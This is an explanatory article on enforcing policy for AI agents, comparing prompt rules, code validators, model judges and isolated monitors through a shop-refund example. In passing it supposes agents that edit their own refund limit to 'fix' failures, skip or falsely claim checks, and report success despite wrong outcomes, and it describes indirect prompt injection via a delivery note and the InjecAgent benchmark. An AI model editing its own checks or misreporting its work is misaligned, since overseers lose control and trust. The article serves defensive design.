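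The sums also leave out the cost of violations that a prompt fails to prevent. If 1% of refunds are $30 too high, the expected loss is $0.30 per decision, more than 600 times the cost of the retries. Comparing token prices is enough to choose between a longer prompt and a validator only when a violation costs almost nothing, for example because the tool itself rejects the call.

### What caching changes

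Providers can store the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it in later calls. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges $2.50 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.10 per million to read it back, a twentieth of the normal price. If 2,500 of the 3,000 input tokens come from the cache, the call costs $0.00425 and retries add $0.00022 per decision. The amount spent on retries would buy 2,237 tokens of rules at the cached price, over nine times as many as before.

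The discount depends on how often the text is already in the cache when a call is made. If it is there for 90% of calls, the average price is $0.34 per million tokens, because the other 10% incur the charge for storing it again. If it is there for less than about 21% of calls, caching costs more than sending the text normally. A shop that gets one enquiry an hour would pay to store its policy again for nearly every customer, although later calls in the same conversation could still reuse it.

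Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured the savings from caching on web research tasks, using a 10,000-token system prompt and 40 sessions per setting. With the best setting for each of four models, caching reduced costs by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%. Caching everything, including tool results that no later session would reuse, made GPT-4o 8.8% slower to respond.

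Very short prompts can't be cached. In January 2026 the minimum was 1,024 tokens for the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study and 4,096 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A prompt just above the minimum can therefore be cheaper than one just below it. If Sonnet 5.5 also has a minimum of 1,024 tokens, a 900-token prompt costs $0.0018 per call, while an 1,100-token prompt costs $0.00011 when it comes from the cache.

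A cached prompt also has to match the new one exactly from the first token. If the harness writes order 1042's refundable balance at the top of the prompt, everything after it loses the discount and the call in the example costs $0.009 again, so the balance should go at the end. Lumer and colleagues point out that changing the list of tools has the same effect. Hiding the refund tool after day 30 would prevent some rejected calls, but the lost discount could add $0.00475 to the next call, about 21 times the average cost of retries. Leaving the tool in place and letting the validator reject late refunds will often be cheaper.

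### A model judge on every action

A judge adds a second model call to every proposal, including those it approves. Suppose it reads the same 3,000 tokens as the agent and writes a 100-token verdict. With Sonnet 5.5 as judge, each verdict costs $0.007 without caching, nearly as much as the agent's own call. With Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, each verdict costs $0.00035.

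The table shows the total added cost per accepted action at 95% acceptance and how much prompt text the same money would buy. In the last two columns, both the agent and the judge read 2,500 tokens from the cache.

| Check | Added cost, no cache | Equivalent prompt text | Added cost, with cache | Equivalent cached text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | $0.00047 | 237 tokens | $0.00022 | 2,237 tokens |
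| Haiku 5.5 as judge | $0.00084 | 421 tokens | $0.00036 | 3,553 tokens |
| Sonnet 5.5 as judge | $0.0078 | 3,921 tokens | $0.0026 | 25,921 tokens |

The shop could put a policy of several pages in every prompt for the price of the Sonnet judge. The Haiku judge costs less than twice as much as the code check, so its error rate matters more than its price. One false rejection that takes $3 of staff time to sort out costs as much as several thousand of the Haiku judge's verdicts.

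The shop can also reserve the judge for actions that code cannot settle. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that sends 3.1% of decisions to a judge. At that rate, Sonnet's verdicts would add about $0.0002 per decision.

### How long the checks take

A comparison in code takes almost no time. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) turned written policies into code rules that averaged 3 microseconds per decision. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds for a policy check on a local agent's actions. Reading and writing records usually takes longer than applying the rule. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), a full round of checks took about 0.2 milliseconds in memory, but in a real product with a database, scanning the content took 3.7 milliseconds and writing the audit record took 6.3.

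Model judges usually take more than a second per check. The judge in *Agent-Sentry* took 1.2 seconds per call. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports 1.57 seconds per step for its guard model and 3.75 seconds for the GPT-5.5 agent it was checking. Llama Guard, which returns only a safe-or-unsafe label, took 0.15 seconds. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), where the judge reads the whole dialogue, the median delay for an approved action was 7.9 seconds, or 2.6 with a smaller judge. The full-sized judges added an average of 13 to 45 seconds per task.

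A formal solver falls between the two. *VIGIL* (2026) reports 0.27 seconds for the solver's check and 4.38 seconds in total, nearly all of it spent on a model call that translates the rules. The harness can store and reuse that translation.

Extra prompt text also adds little delay. Lumer and colleagues found that GPT-4o took 4.29 seconds to start answering a 50,000-token prompt without a cache and 1.70 seconds with one. The difference suggests about 0.05 milliseconds per token, so 237 extra tokens would add roughly 12 milliseconds and 4,000 tokens about 0.2 seconds. Newer models may differ.

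Most of the delay from a code validator comes from retries. If a model call takes 3.75 seconds and 5% of proposals fail, retries add about 0.2 seconds per decision on average, but affected customers wait at least 3.75 seconds longer.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, argues against using a second model call as a runtime check, because the call doubles the delay and is as unpredictable as the behaviour it is meant to limit. It recommends turning such judgements into a fixed rule or a trained classifier. That works when the same question recurs often enough to supply examples, but it is less helpful for judging whether a customer has asked for a refund.

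### The cost of writing the rules

For most teams, the largest cost of a code validator is writing and testing it. Yu and colleagues compared three ways of getting the rules for the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Agents completed 42.8% of tasks with 16 rules that an engineer wrote by hand, 46.4% with rules that a frontier model produced for $1.02, and 47.6% with ten rules that a 26-billion-parameter model produced on local hardware, with no charge for its 40 calls. Only the difference between the local model's rules and the hand-written ones was statistically significant.

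The $1.02 is misleading, because a model's first draft of the rules is mostly unusable. When Yu and colleagues turned off the code that checks the drafts, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work. One retail rule blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two lookup tools needed for authentication. Their compiler finds such faults by comparing each rule with the tools and their inputs.

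The compiler misses rules that run without errors but misstate the policy. One rule blocked cabin upgrades on basic-economy tickets, which the airline's policy permits. The engineer's hand-written rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

Hand-written checks also vary in quality. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) audited the rejections from a set of candidate checks for the airline agent. The cancellation check was right in all 161 of its rejections, but the baggage check was right in only two of 42, and removing it raised the success rate.

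Suppose, with invented figures, that a refund check costs $800 to write and test and $200 a month to maintain, or $3,200 in its first year. That is less than a cent per decision for a shop that decides 1,000 refunds a day, and 88 cents for one that decides ten. If the prompt alone leaves 1% of decisions wrong, the check pays for itself in the larger shop when the average violation costs more than about $0.88, and in the smaller shop when it costs more than about $88. If overpayments average $30, the smaller shop would do better to add a sentence to the prompt and review its accounts occasionally.

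### What checks add when the prompt states the policy

In both studies, the agents already had the airline's policy in their prompts. Without checks, 234 of the 353 changes (66.3%) that Yu and colleagues' agent made to the airline's records broke a rule the researchers had encoded. With the local model's rules in place, only three of 116 changes did, and the share of completed tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. The 66.3% figure depends partly on a strict reading of the policy, under which every change needs its own confirmation. It falls to 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several changes.

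Reddy, Challaram and Basu added four checks, and GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second round with new random seeds reproduced the gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, in a single round. For GPT-4o mini, success rose by 19 points on tasks where a check rejected something and by five on the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

The gain disappeared where the tools enforced their own rules. On eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% without the checks to 57.8% with them. This difference could again be due to chance, and a bug in one check had blocked some corrected calls. A shop whose payment system already rejects excessive refunds has little reason to repeat the check in the harness.

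Neither study tested whether a longer or more forceful prompt would achieve the same gain. Yu and colleagues did test a language-model judge based on *PolicyGuard*. The agent completed 47.2% of tasks with it, about the same as with the code rules, but the average conversation took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3.

### LIFE-HARNESS

Xu and colleagues come closer to comparing prompt text with action checks. Their system, LIFE-HARNESS, first released in May 2026 and revised since, has four layers:

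- The **contract layer** adds rules and warnings to the tool descriptions in the prompt.
- The **skill layer** finds the most relevant piece of advice from past tasks and adds it to the prompt.
- The **action layer** checks each proposal, repairs obvious format errors and blocks calls that are bound to fail.
- The **trajectory layer** watches what happens after each action, looks for loops and stalled progress, and suggests how to recover.

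In the airline version, some rules appear in two layers. For example, the contract layer lists the four conditions under which a customer may cancel, and the action layer checks a proposed cancellation against them.

GPT-5.5 wrote the layers and revised them over six rounds, using the failures of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on up to 50 training tasks per round. Xu and colleagues kept a revision only if it raised accuracy on that round's tasks. They then froze the layers and tested them on new tasks. Qwen3-4B's average success rate rose from 27.9% to 59.5% on four general agent tasks and from 36.3% to 71.0% on three customer-service tasks.

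Prompt-only optimisation, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the agent's instructions, improved on the original prompts, but LIFE-HARNESS scored higher on all seven tasks. LIFE-HARNESS also adds prompt text and loop detection, so this result doesn't show that action checks alone beat a better prompt. A model with 4 billion parameters may also benefit less from detailed instructions than a larger one would.

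Xu and colleagues removed one layer at a time to see how much each mattered. The table shows the small model's drop in accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy with the full system, so a fall from 60% to 30% counts as 50%.

| Task | Contract | Skill | Action | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 8.3% | 8.3% | 61.7% | 3.3% |
| Retail service | 17.5% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Telecom service | 16.0% | 17.4% | 10.1% | 36.2% |
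| ALFWorld (household text game) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 86.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 4.4% | 2.2% | 6.6% | 26.4% |
| OS (command line) | 14.1% | 14.1% | 59.6% | 14.1% |
| DBBench (database queries) | 16.9% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Airline service has many rules that code can compute, such as payment totals, baggage fees and cancellation conditions. Removing the action layer cut accuracy there from 60% to about 23%, while removing the rules text cut it to 55%. However, there were only 20 test tasks, so that five-point drop is equivalent to one task.

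The 23% is lower than the 35% the model scored with no harness. The model also scored below its no-harness result on the command-line task without the action layer and on ALFWorld without the trajectory layer. The layers evidently depend on one another, possibly because advice that makes the agent act more readily does harm when nothing blocks its mistakes. The table therefore can't show what any layer would achieve alone, and Xu and colleagues did not test the action layer by itself.

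The layers also do more than their names suggest. On the command-line task, the action layer recovers tool calls the model wrote in the wrong format, so part of its effect there comes from lenient parsing. In ALFWorld, the trajectory layer tracks objects and places and proposes a specific next move, so it is closer to a planner than a loop detector. Legality checks mattered little in that game because the agent's main problem was wandering around, making legal moves that led to no progress.

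On DBBench, removing the contract layer, which gives the model the exact table and column names, hurt performance the most. A check can reject a query with a wrong column name, but the model needs the right name to fix it.

The same frozen harness helped stronger models much less. Averaged over the seven tasks, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points for GPT 5.5, 4.4 for Opus 4.8 and 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy improved in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and task, stayed the same in two and fell in one. Some gains were still large, as in retail service, where Opus 4.8 rose from 72.5% to 84.2% and Gemini from 68.3% to 80.8%, while GPT 5.5 stayed at 72.5%. A harness built from the frontier models' own failures might have helped them more.

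Building the airline version used 36 million tokens, not counting the test runs. At the example prices, that would cost between $72 and $361, depending on how many were output tokens. The first round used half of the 36 million. Accuracy on the training tasks was 57% after that round and 60% after the sixth.

Small models gain most from a harness, so a harness may save more money by making a cheaper model good enough than by reducing retries. In one budget-approval task from *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), an automated optimiser removed unneeded tools, rewrote the prompt as a step-by-step procedure and added a guard against loops. A small model then matched a frontier model at 8% of the cost. The example doesn't separate the effects of the three changes.

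### Which rules belong where

A rule that code can check against reliable records belongs in a validator if violations are serious or decisions are frequent enough to justify maintaining it. Prompt text is especially weak when the customer gives false information, as in one airline task where the customer misleads the agent to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Reddy, Challaram and Basu report that agents with checks handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without succeeded at most once in 16. The agents that failed had the rule in their prompts but believed the customer, so restating the rule would not have helped.

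Rules that depend on context, such as "offer the remedy that causes the customer least trouble", belong in the prompt. A 30-token instruction costs $0.00006 per call without caching, about 1% of the price of a Sonnet judge. A judge makes sense for the few actions where misreading the rule would be expensive.

The model also needs to know some rules when it plans, even if code enforces them. An agent that doesn't know about the 30-day limit may promise a refund and then have to take it back. If it doesn't know that refunds above $40 need a photograph, it will ask for one only after a rejection. Rejections alone may not lead to a workable plan. In another airline task, the checks repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini's proposals, and the model failed all five attempts.

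Code can compute the refund limit and the model can use it for planning, so the shop should state it in the prompt and enforce it in code. The table applies the example prices to the earlier 1,000 conversations, in which the model proposes $80 in 60% of cases without the extra prompt sentence and 5% with it. It assumes one refund decision per conversation, 3.75 seconds per call and retries until a proposal passes, and it leaves out the cost of writing the check.

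| Set-up | Model cost | Average time per decision | Overpaid refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $9.00 | 3.75 s | $18,000 |
| Sentence in the prompt | $9.04 | 3.75 s | $1,500 |
| Validator | $22.50 | 9.4 s | $0 |
| Both | $9.52 | 3.9 s | $0 |

The sentence costs 4 cents and saves about $13 in retries, and the validator stops the $1,500 in overpayments that the sentence misses.

Compliance falls as rules accumulate in the prompt, so not every rule the validator enforces belongs there. The shop can use the rejection log to choose which ones to include. If the model breaks a rule once in 1,000 decisions, the retries add the equivalent of only four or five uncached tokens per decision, so the shop can leave that rule to the validator unless the model needs it for planning.

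## Should validation sit inside or outside the model's control?

A validator prevents every overpaid refund only if it runs before each refund, applies the shop's current rule and reads correct records. Whether it meets these conditions depends largely on how much of the check the agent controls.

### Four places for the refund check

The simplest arrangement leaves validation to the model. The shop adds a sentence to the prompt, such as "Before proposing a refund, confirm that it fits the refundable balance." The model may skip the check, or write that it has checked the balance without looking it up. If it overlooked the earlier $30 refund on order 1042 when choosing the amount, it may well overlook it again when checking.

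The shop can instead offer the model the "check refund" tool. Its result is exact, but the model decides whether to call the tool and whether to act on the result.

The harness can also run the check itself before every refund, whatever the model writes. But the refund limit might be in a settings file that the agent can edit, as a hook is when a Claude Code user puts it in the project's own settings. If someone then asks the agent to find out why refunds keep failing, it might "fix" the problem by changing the limit.

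Finally, the shop can move the payment credentials from the agent to a separate payment service, which checks each proposed refund against the database and pays only the permitted ones. The agent can submit proposals to this service but cannot change its code, rules or records. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, assumes the same division. The agent may call the interface that executes actions, but it may not change the policy or issue approvals.

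| Placement | Who can skip the check | Who can alter it | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to self-check | The model | Whoever writes the prompt | The model's own errors and anything it reads |
| Optional checking tool | The model | The tool's developers | Wrong arguments from the model, false records |
| Harness check with editable settings | The agent, if it changes the settings | The agent and the developers | False or outdated records |
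| Separate payment service | Anyone with another way to pay | Its administrators | False or outdated records |

Establishing who can alter a check takes some care. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of finding out whether a particular user could read a file. This means asking whether the user has access now, whether they can change the file's permissions, and whether they can change who may change those permissions. The shop should ask the same questions about its agent and the refund limit.

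### How often agents run an optional check

Coding agents seldom check their work unprompted. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) counted how often seven models ran a recognisable checking command after editing files in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Depending on the model, agents ran a check before the next edit after 7% to 17% of turns with edits. When the harness sent a reminder after an edit, they ran a check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. These figures are not failure rates, because not every edit needs its own check and the count misses checks in unusual forms. They do suggest that reminders make checking much more common but don't ensure it. A model that runs a check also may not use the result. In *LLM CHESS*, some models requested the list of legal moves and then played an illegal one.

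Suppose the shop's agent calls "check refund" before 70% of its refunds and always follows the answer. With the refund rule in the prompt, the model proposed an $80 refund in 50 of the earlier 1,000 conversations. The tool would catch 35 of those proposals, and the other 15 would cost the shop $450. This assumes the model checks bad refunds as often as good ones. A model that has misread the order may be less likely to check, so the real loss could be higher.

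### Requirements from 1972 and 1975

The separate payment service follows a design from the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and its advisers worried about a legitimate user who might write a program to reach other people's data. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

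- **Tamper-proof.** If the agent can edit the refund limit, the check no longer protects the shop.
- **Always invoked.** Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism. If a nightly script can issue refunds unchecked, the shop has to protect and test that script as carefully as the check itself.
- **Small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

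Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that protection while the operating system was working on the program's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't solve this, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. An agent's harness can also be too large to verify. Nobody will verify every line of a harness that has tens of thousands, but a refund check in its own service might need only 20 lines.

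Saltzer and Schroeder call the requirement to check every access "complete mediation". It covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. They are also sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then, as the balance on order 1042 can.

They also recommend refusing access unless a rule grants it. Suppose the shop adds a tool for issuing store credit and forgets to write a rule for it. If the default is to refuse, the tool doesn't work and someone soon complains, but if the default is to allow, the tool runs unchecked and the shop may not notice for months.

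The same choice arises when a check crashes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu let the agent's call go ahead if one of their airline checks crashed, so that bugs in the checks would not block legitimate work. That was reasonable in a simulation, but a shop that did the same would pay refunds without checking them whenever its database was unavailable.

A shop that meets all of these requirements still depends on other controls. Anderson's design relies on the system having correctly identified its users. If someone has logged in with a customer's stolen password, the payment service will apply the customer's rules to the intruder.

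### What the model can check better

A check under the model's control can use the whole conversation. Suppose a customer asks for $50 because a part is missing, then later writes that the part has turned up. The shop's records haven't changed, so the refund is still in A(s) and the payment service would pay it. A model that reads the second message can decide not to issue the refund.

The model may also detect a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, whereas an outside monitor, as *Agenra* acknowledges, cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy. Checks by the model are also easy to set up, since neither an instruction nor a checking tool needs a new service or new credentials.

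An optional tool also helps with planning, because the agent can look up the refundable balance before it offers the customer anything.

In tests by Oh and colleagues, agents completed many more tasks when their own model looked for evidence against each action. A model can therefore catch many of its own mistakes when it has a method for finding them and evidence to consult.

The model has more trouble when no error appears. Reddy, Challaram and Basu found that in 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures on the airline tasks, the final database was in the wrong state although no tool had returned an error. The agent could then report success, and staff reading the conversation would see no sign of the failure. Repeating the task didn't reliably help either. The model succeeded in 29.6% of attempts but completed only 8.0% of tasks in all five attempts.

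The shop can keep the advantages for planning without relying on the model to run the check. It can offer "check refund" as a tool and have the payment service run the same function before it pays. Because both use the same function, the service won't refuse an amount the tool approved unless the order has changed in between.

### What the payment service can guarantee

The payment service applies the same test however the model arrived at its proposal. The model may have subtracted wrongly, or the customer may have talked it into an exception. It may have read a delivery note containing hidden instructions to refund the full price, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. In each case the model proposes $80, and the service compares that with $50. The service doesn't read the conversation or the delivery note, so their wording cannot affect the check.

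More capable models still need such a check. In the airline tests, at least one check rejected a call in 43 of 250 runs with GPT-5.2. Some of those rejections may have been mistaken, because the baggage check was unreliable.

Because the service ignores the conversation, it also cannot take an action's purpose into account. This problem motivates *Kairos* (2026), a monitor that runs on the same computer as the agent. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where a value came from, which a monitor can only estimate, and on what the user wants, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that must allow or block each action immediately will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

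*Kairos* adds the option of holding an action. The agent continues as if the action had gone through, and the monitor later releases or discards it. For the customer whose missing part turned up, a ten-minute hold on the refund would leave time for the second message to arrive. The agent would have to wait before telling the customer that the money is on its way, because the refund may never happen. Holding doesn't work for actions whose result the agent needs at once, such as fetching a page.

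Requiring a person to approve every action would let someone check each action's purpose, but Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software vendor Coralogix, argues in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that it makes agents nearly useless during incidents. He would let read-only queries run automatically and require approval only for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage.

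An outside check also has to cover every route to the action. This is much easier for the shop's agent, which has four tools and only one that moves money, than for an agent that runs shell commands. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for shell agents, points out that earlier monitors assume structured calls whose effects are known in advance. It is often unclear from a shell command's text what it will do, and running it to find out may change the system or send data elsewhere.

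Checks in the harness have a similar limit. According to *ActPlane* (2026), they cover the requests that pass through the harness but not everything a program does once it is running. The operating system can restrict a running program's access to files and networks, but it controls resources rather than business actions, and its errors tend to confuse the agent. For example, a model can't learn from "Permission denied" that only $50 is refundable. A shop can avoid most of these problems by not giving its refund agent a shell.

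Saltzer and Schroeder warn that focusing on protections that seem logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the whole system. For example, the payment service offers little protection if an old payment key is still in the agent's configuration.

### Google's model judge outside the agent

Placing a check outside the agent doesn't require writing it as code. Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, put a model judge there. According to Google Cloud's overview, a check proceeds as follows:

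1. The agent's model replies with a proposed tool call.
2. A gateway intercepts the reply before it reaches the agent and sends the call, the conversation and the company's rules to a separate policy engine.
3. A language model in the engine decides whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules, which administrators write in plain English.
4. If either answer is no, the engine replaces the call with a denial message, so the agent never receives the call.

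In one of Google's examples, a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, so the engine rejects a call to refund an $89 order. A comparison in code would take less compute and give the same answer every time. The judge is more useful for the $50 refund, which breaks no numerical limit but isn't what the customer asked for.

The agent can't skip or edit this check, but the check is still a language model. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat warns in Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* that verdicts "may vary". She recommends reviewing them first in a dry-run mode, which records verdicts without blocking anything. A large language model can't meet Anderson's requirement for complete analysis and testing. Other model judges have missed forbidden actions and refused allowed ones. Google presents the feature as a complement to ordinary access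 controls. In Google's *Driving Developer Excellence*, one gateway applies both fixed access rules and plain-English rules.

The judge can also be wrong when a relevant fact is missing from its input, which consists of the conversation, the agent's instructions and the written rules. Sehrawat advises developers to put any facts that a rule depends on into the agent's instructions. For order 1042, the judge could take the earlier $30 refund into account only if the conversation or the instructions mentioned it.

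In a more worrying example from Google Cloud's guide to writing the rules, a rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The judge blocks the campaign, then allows it after the user writes that a named manager has approved the $50,000 budget, because it treats this statement as documentation of the approval. A company might accept that from its own employees, but a shop can't take a customer's word that a manager has approved an $80 refund. The shop should require an approval record that the payment service can look up.

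Coverage also depends on the configuration. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires the agent to use a supported model interface with streaming (displaying a reply as the model writes it) turned off. Streamed calls produce an error or no verdict. Calls also get no verdict if the administrator hasn't listed the address that the agent uses to reach its model. Google's sample configuration blocks calls when the policy engine fails, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice. Administrators can switch off the comparison with the user's request, leaving only the written rules. In a sample log entry for an approved refund, one verdict used 1,859 tokens.

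### PlanGuard's isolated planner

A judge that reads the whole conversation may read the same hidden instructions as the agent. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, avoid part of this problem with a separate planner. The planner is also a language model, but it sees only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, never the emails or web pages that the agent retrieves. From these it writes a reference set of the actions that the request calls for. PlanGuard then compares each action the agent proposes with the set:

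| Proposed action | What PlanGuard does |
|---|---|
| Same tool and same arguments as an action in the set | Allows it |
| Tool that doesn't appear in the set | Blocks it |
| Tool in the set, but with different arguments | Asks a second model whether the difference is harmless |

The second model is there because the planner and the agent may write the same thing differently, for example "last_week" and "lastweek" for a date range.

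Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases of instructions planted in tool results. Some attacks are meant to do direct harm, such as transferring money, and others to steal data. DeepSeek-V3.2 served as the agent, the planner and the second model. The middle column below shows the results when PlanGuard blocks every mismatch.

| Measure | No defence | Without the second model | Full PlanGuard |
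|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, direct harm | 56.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, data theft | 88.7% | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms, direct-harm cases | – | 27.0% | 1.0% |
| False alarms, data-theft cases | – | 38.0% | 3.3% |

Overall, successful attacks fell from 72.8% to zero, and the false alarm rate was 1.49%. The second model made the method usable, because exact matching alone would have blocked about a third of harmless actions.

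The attack rates without a defence are artificially high because Gong and Deng instructed the agent to carry out any command it found in a tool's result, so that the model's safety training would not hide PlanGuard's effect. The benchmark has 62 attacker tools alongside 17 user tools, so comparing tool names probably stops most of the attacks. The zero attack rates with PlanGuard are therefore weak evidence about attacks that change the arguments of a tool the user asked for.

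The isolation is also incomplete. Retrieved text never reaches the planner, but the second model reads the agent's reasoning, which that text may have influenced. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the judge in Claude Code for a similar reason. Gong and Deng acknowledge another limit. Given the request "Pay the bill in the email," the planner can predict a payment, but it can't know the amount or recipient without reading the email.

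For the shop, PlanGuard and the payment service would catch different errors. If the customer asks only how to clean the product, the reference set should contain no refund, so PlanGuard would block the $50 refund that the payment service allows. If the customer asks for $80, the planner may add an $80 refund to the reference set, because PlanGuard treats the user's instruction as trustworthy. The refund would then pass PlanGuard as an exact match, and only the payment service would stop it.

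*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, also argues for combining checks. It rejects values that are physically inconsistent with a model of the machine, whereas monitors like CaMeL track where a value came from. A false sensor reading from an approved source could pass a check on its origin but fail the physical check. CaMeL derives its plan from the user's request, runs it in a restricted interpreter and solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, another benchmark for planted instructions.

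### Rules that a model writes but cannot change

A model can write a validator without controlling it afterwards. In *AutoHarness*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the code that checked Flash's own moves after the search had finished. A shop can do the same with refund rules if it stores the finished code where the agent can read but not edit it, or cannot access it at all.

Freezing the code prevents later changes but doesn't fix mistakes already in it. Anderson worried about trap doors, hidden ways around the controls that someone might insert while building the system, and recommended that trusted people write the security code in a secure environment. If a model wrote the refund check, staff should read it and test it on known cases before using it. They also need a process for updating it when the shop's policy changes. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend requiring two separate keys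 for important operations. Here the agent could propose a new rule, but the rule would take effect only after one employee approved it and another installed it.

Some systems fix the rules in advance but still use a model to apply them. In VeriGuard, as Yu and colleagues describe it, software proves that the policy code meets its specification, but a language model matches the agent's data to the code's inputs at every check. If the model enters the original price where the code expects the refundable balance, the verified code will approve the wrong refund. *Tether* compiles its verified policy directly into the monitor, but relies on a separate component to work out what a shell command would do. Developers can improve that component without changing the policy, but the verification doesn't cover that component's mistakes.

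The shop can also let the agent tighten a rule but not loosen one. *ConfGuard* describes Progent, which enforces this kind of restriction so that an attack cannot quietly widen the set of allowed actions. If the customer with order 1042 wants compensation only for a cracked lid worth $6, the agent could lower the limit for that conversation from $50 to $6. A hidden instruction that the agent reads later could not raise the limit. If the agent set the limit too low, the customer would have to wait for a member of staff to restore it.
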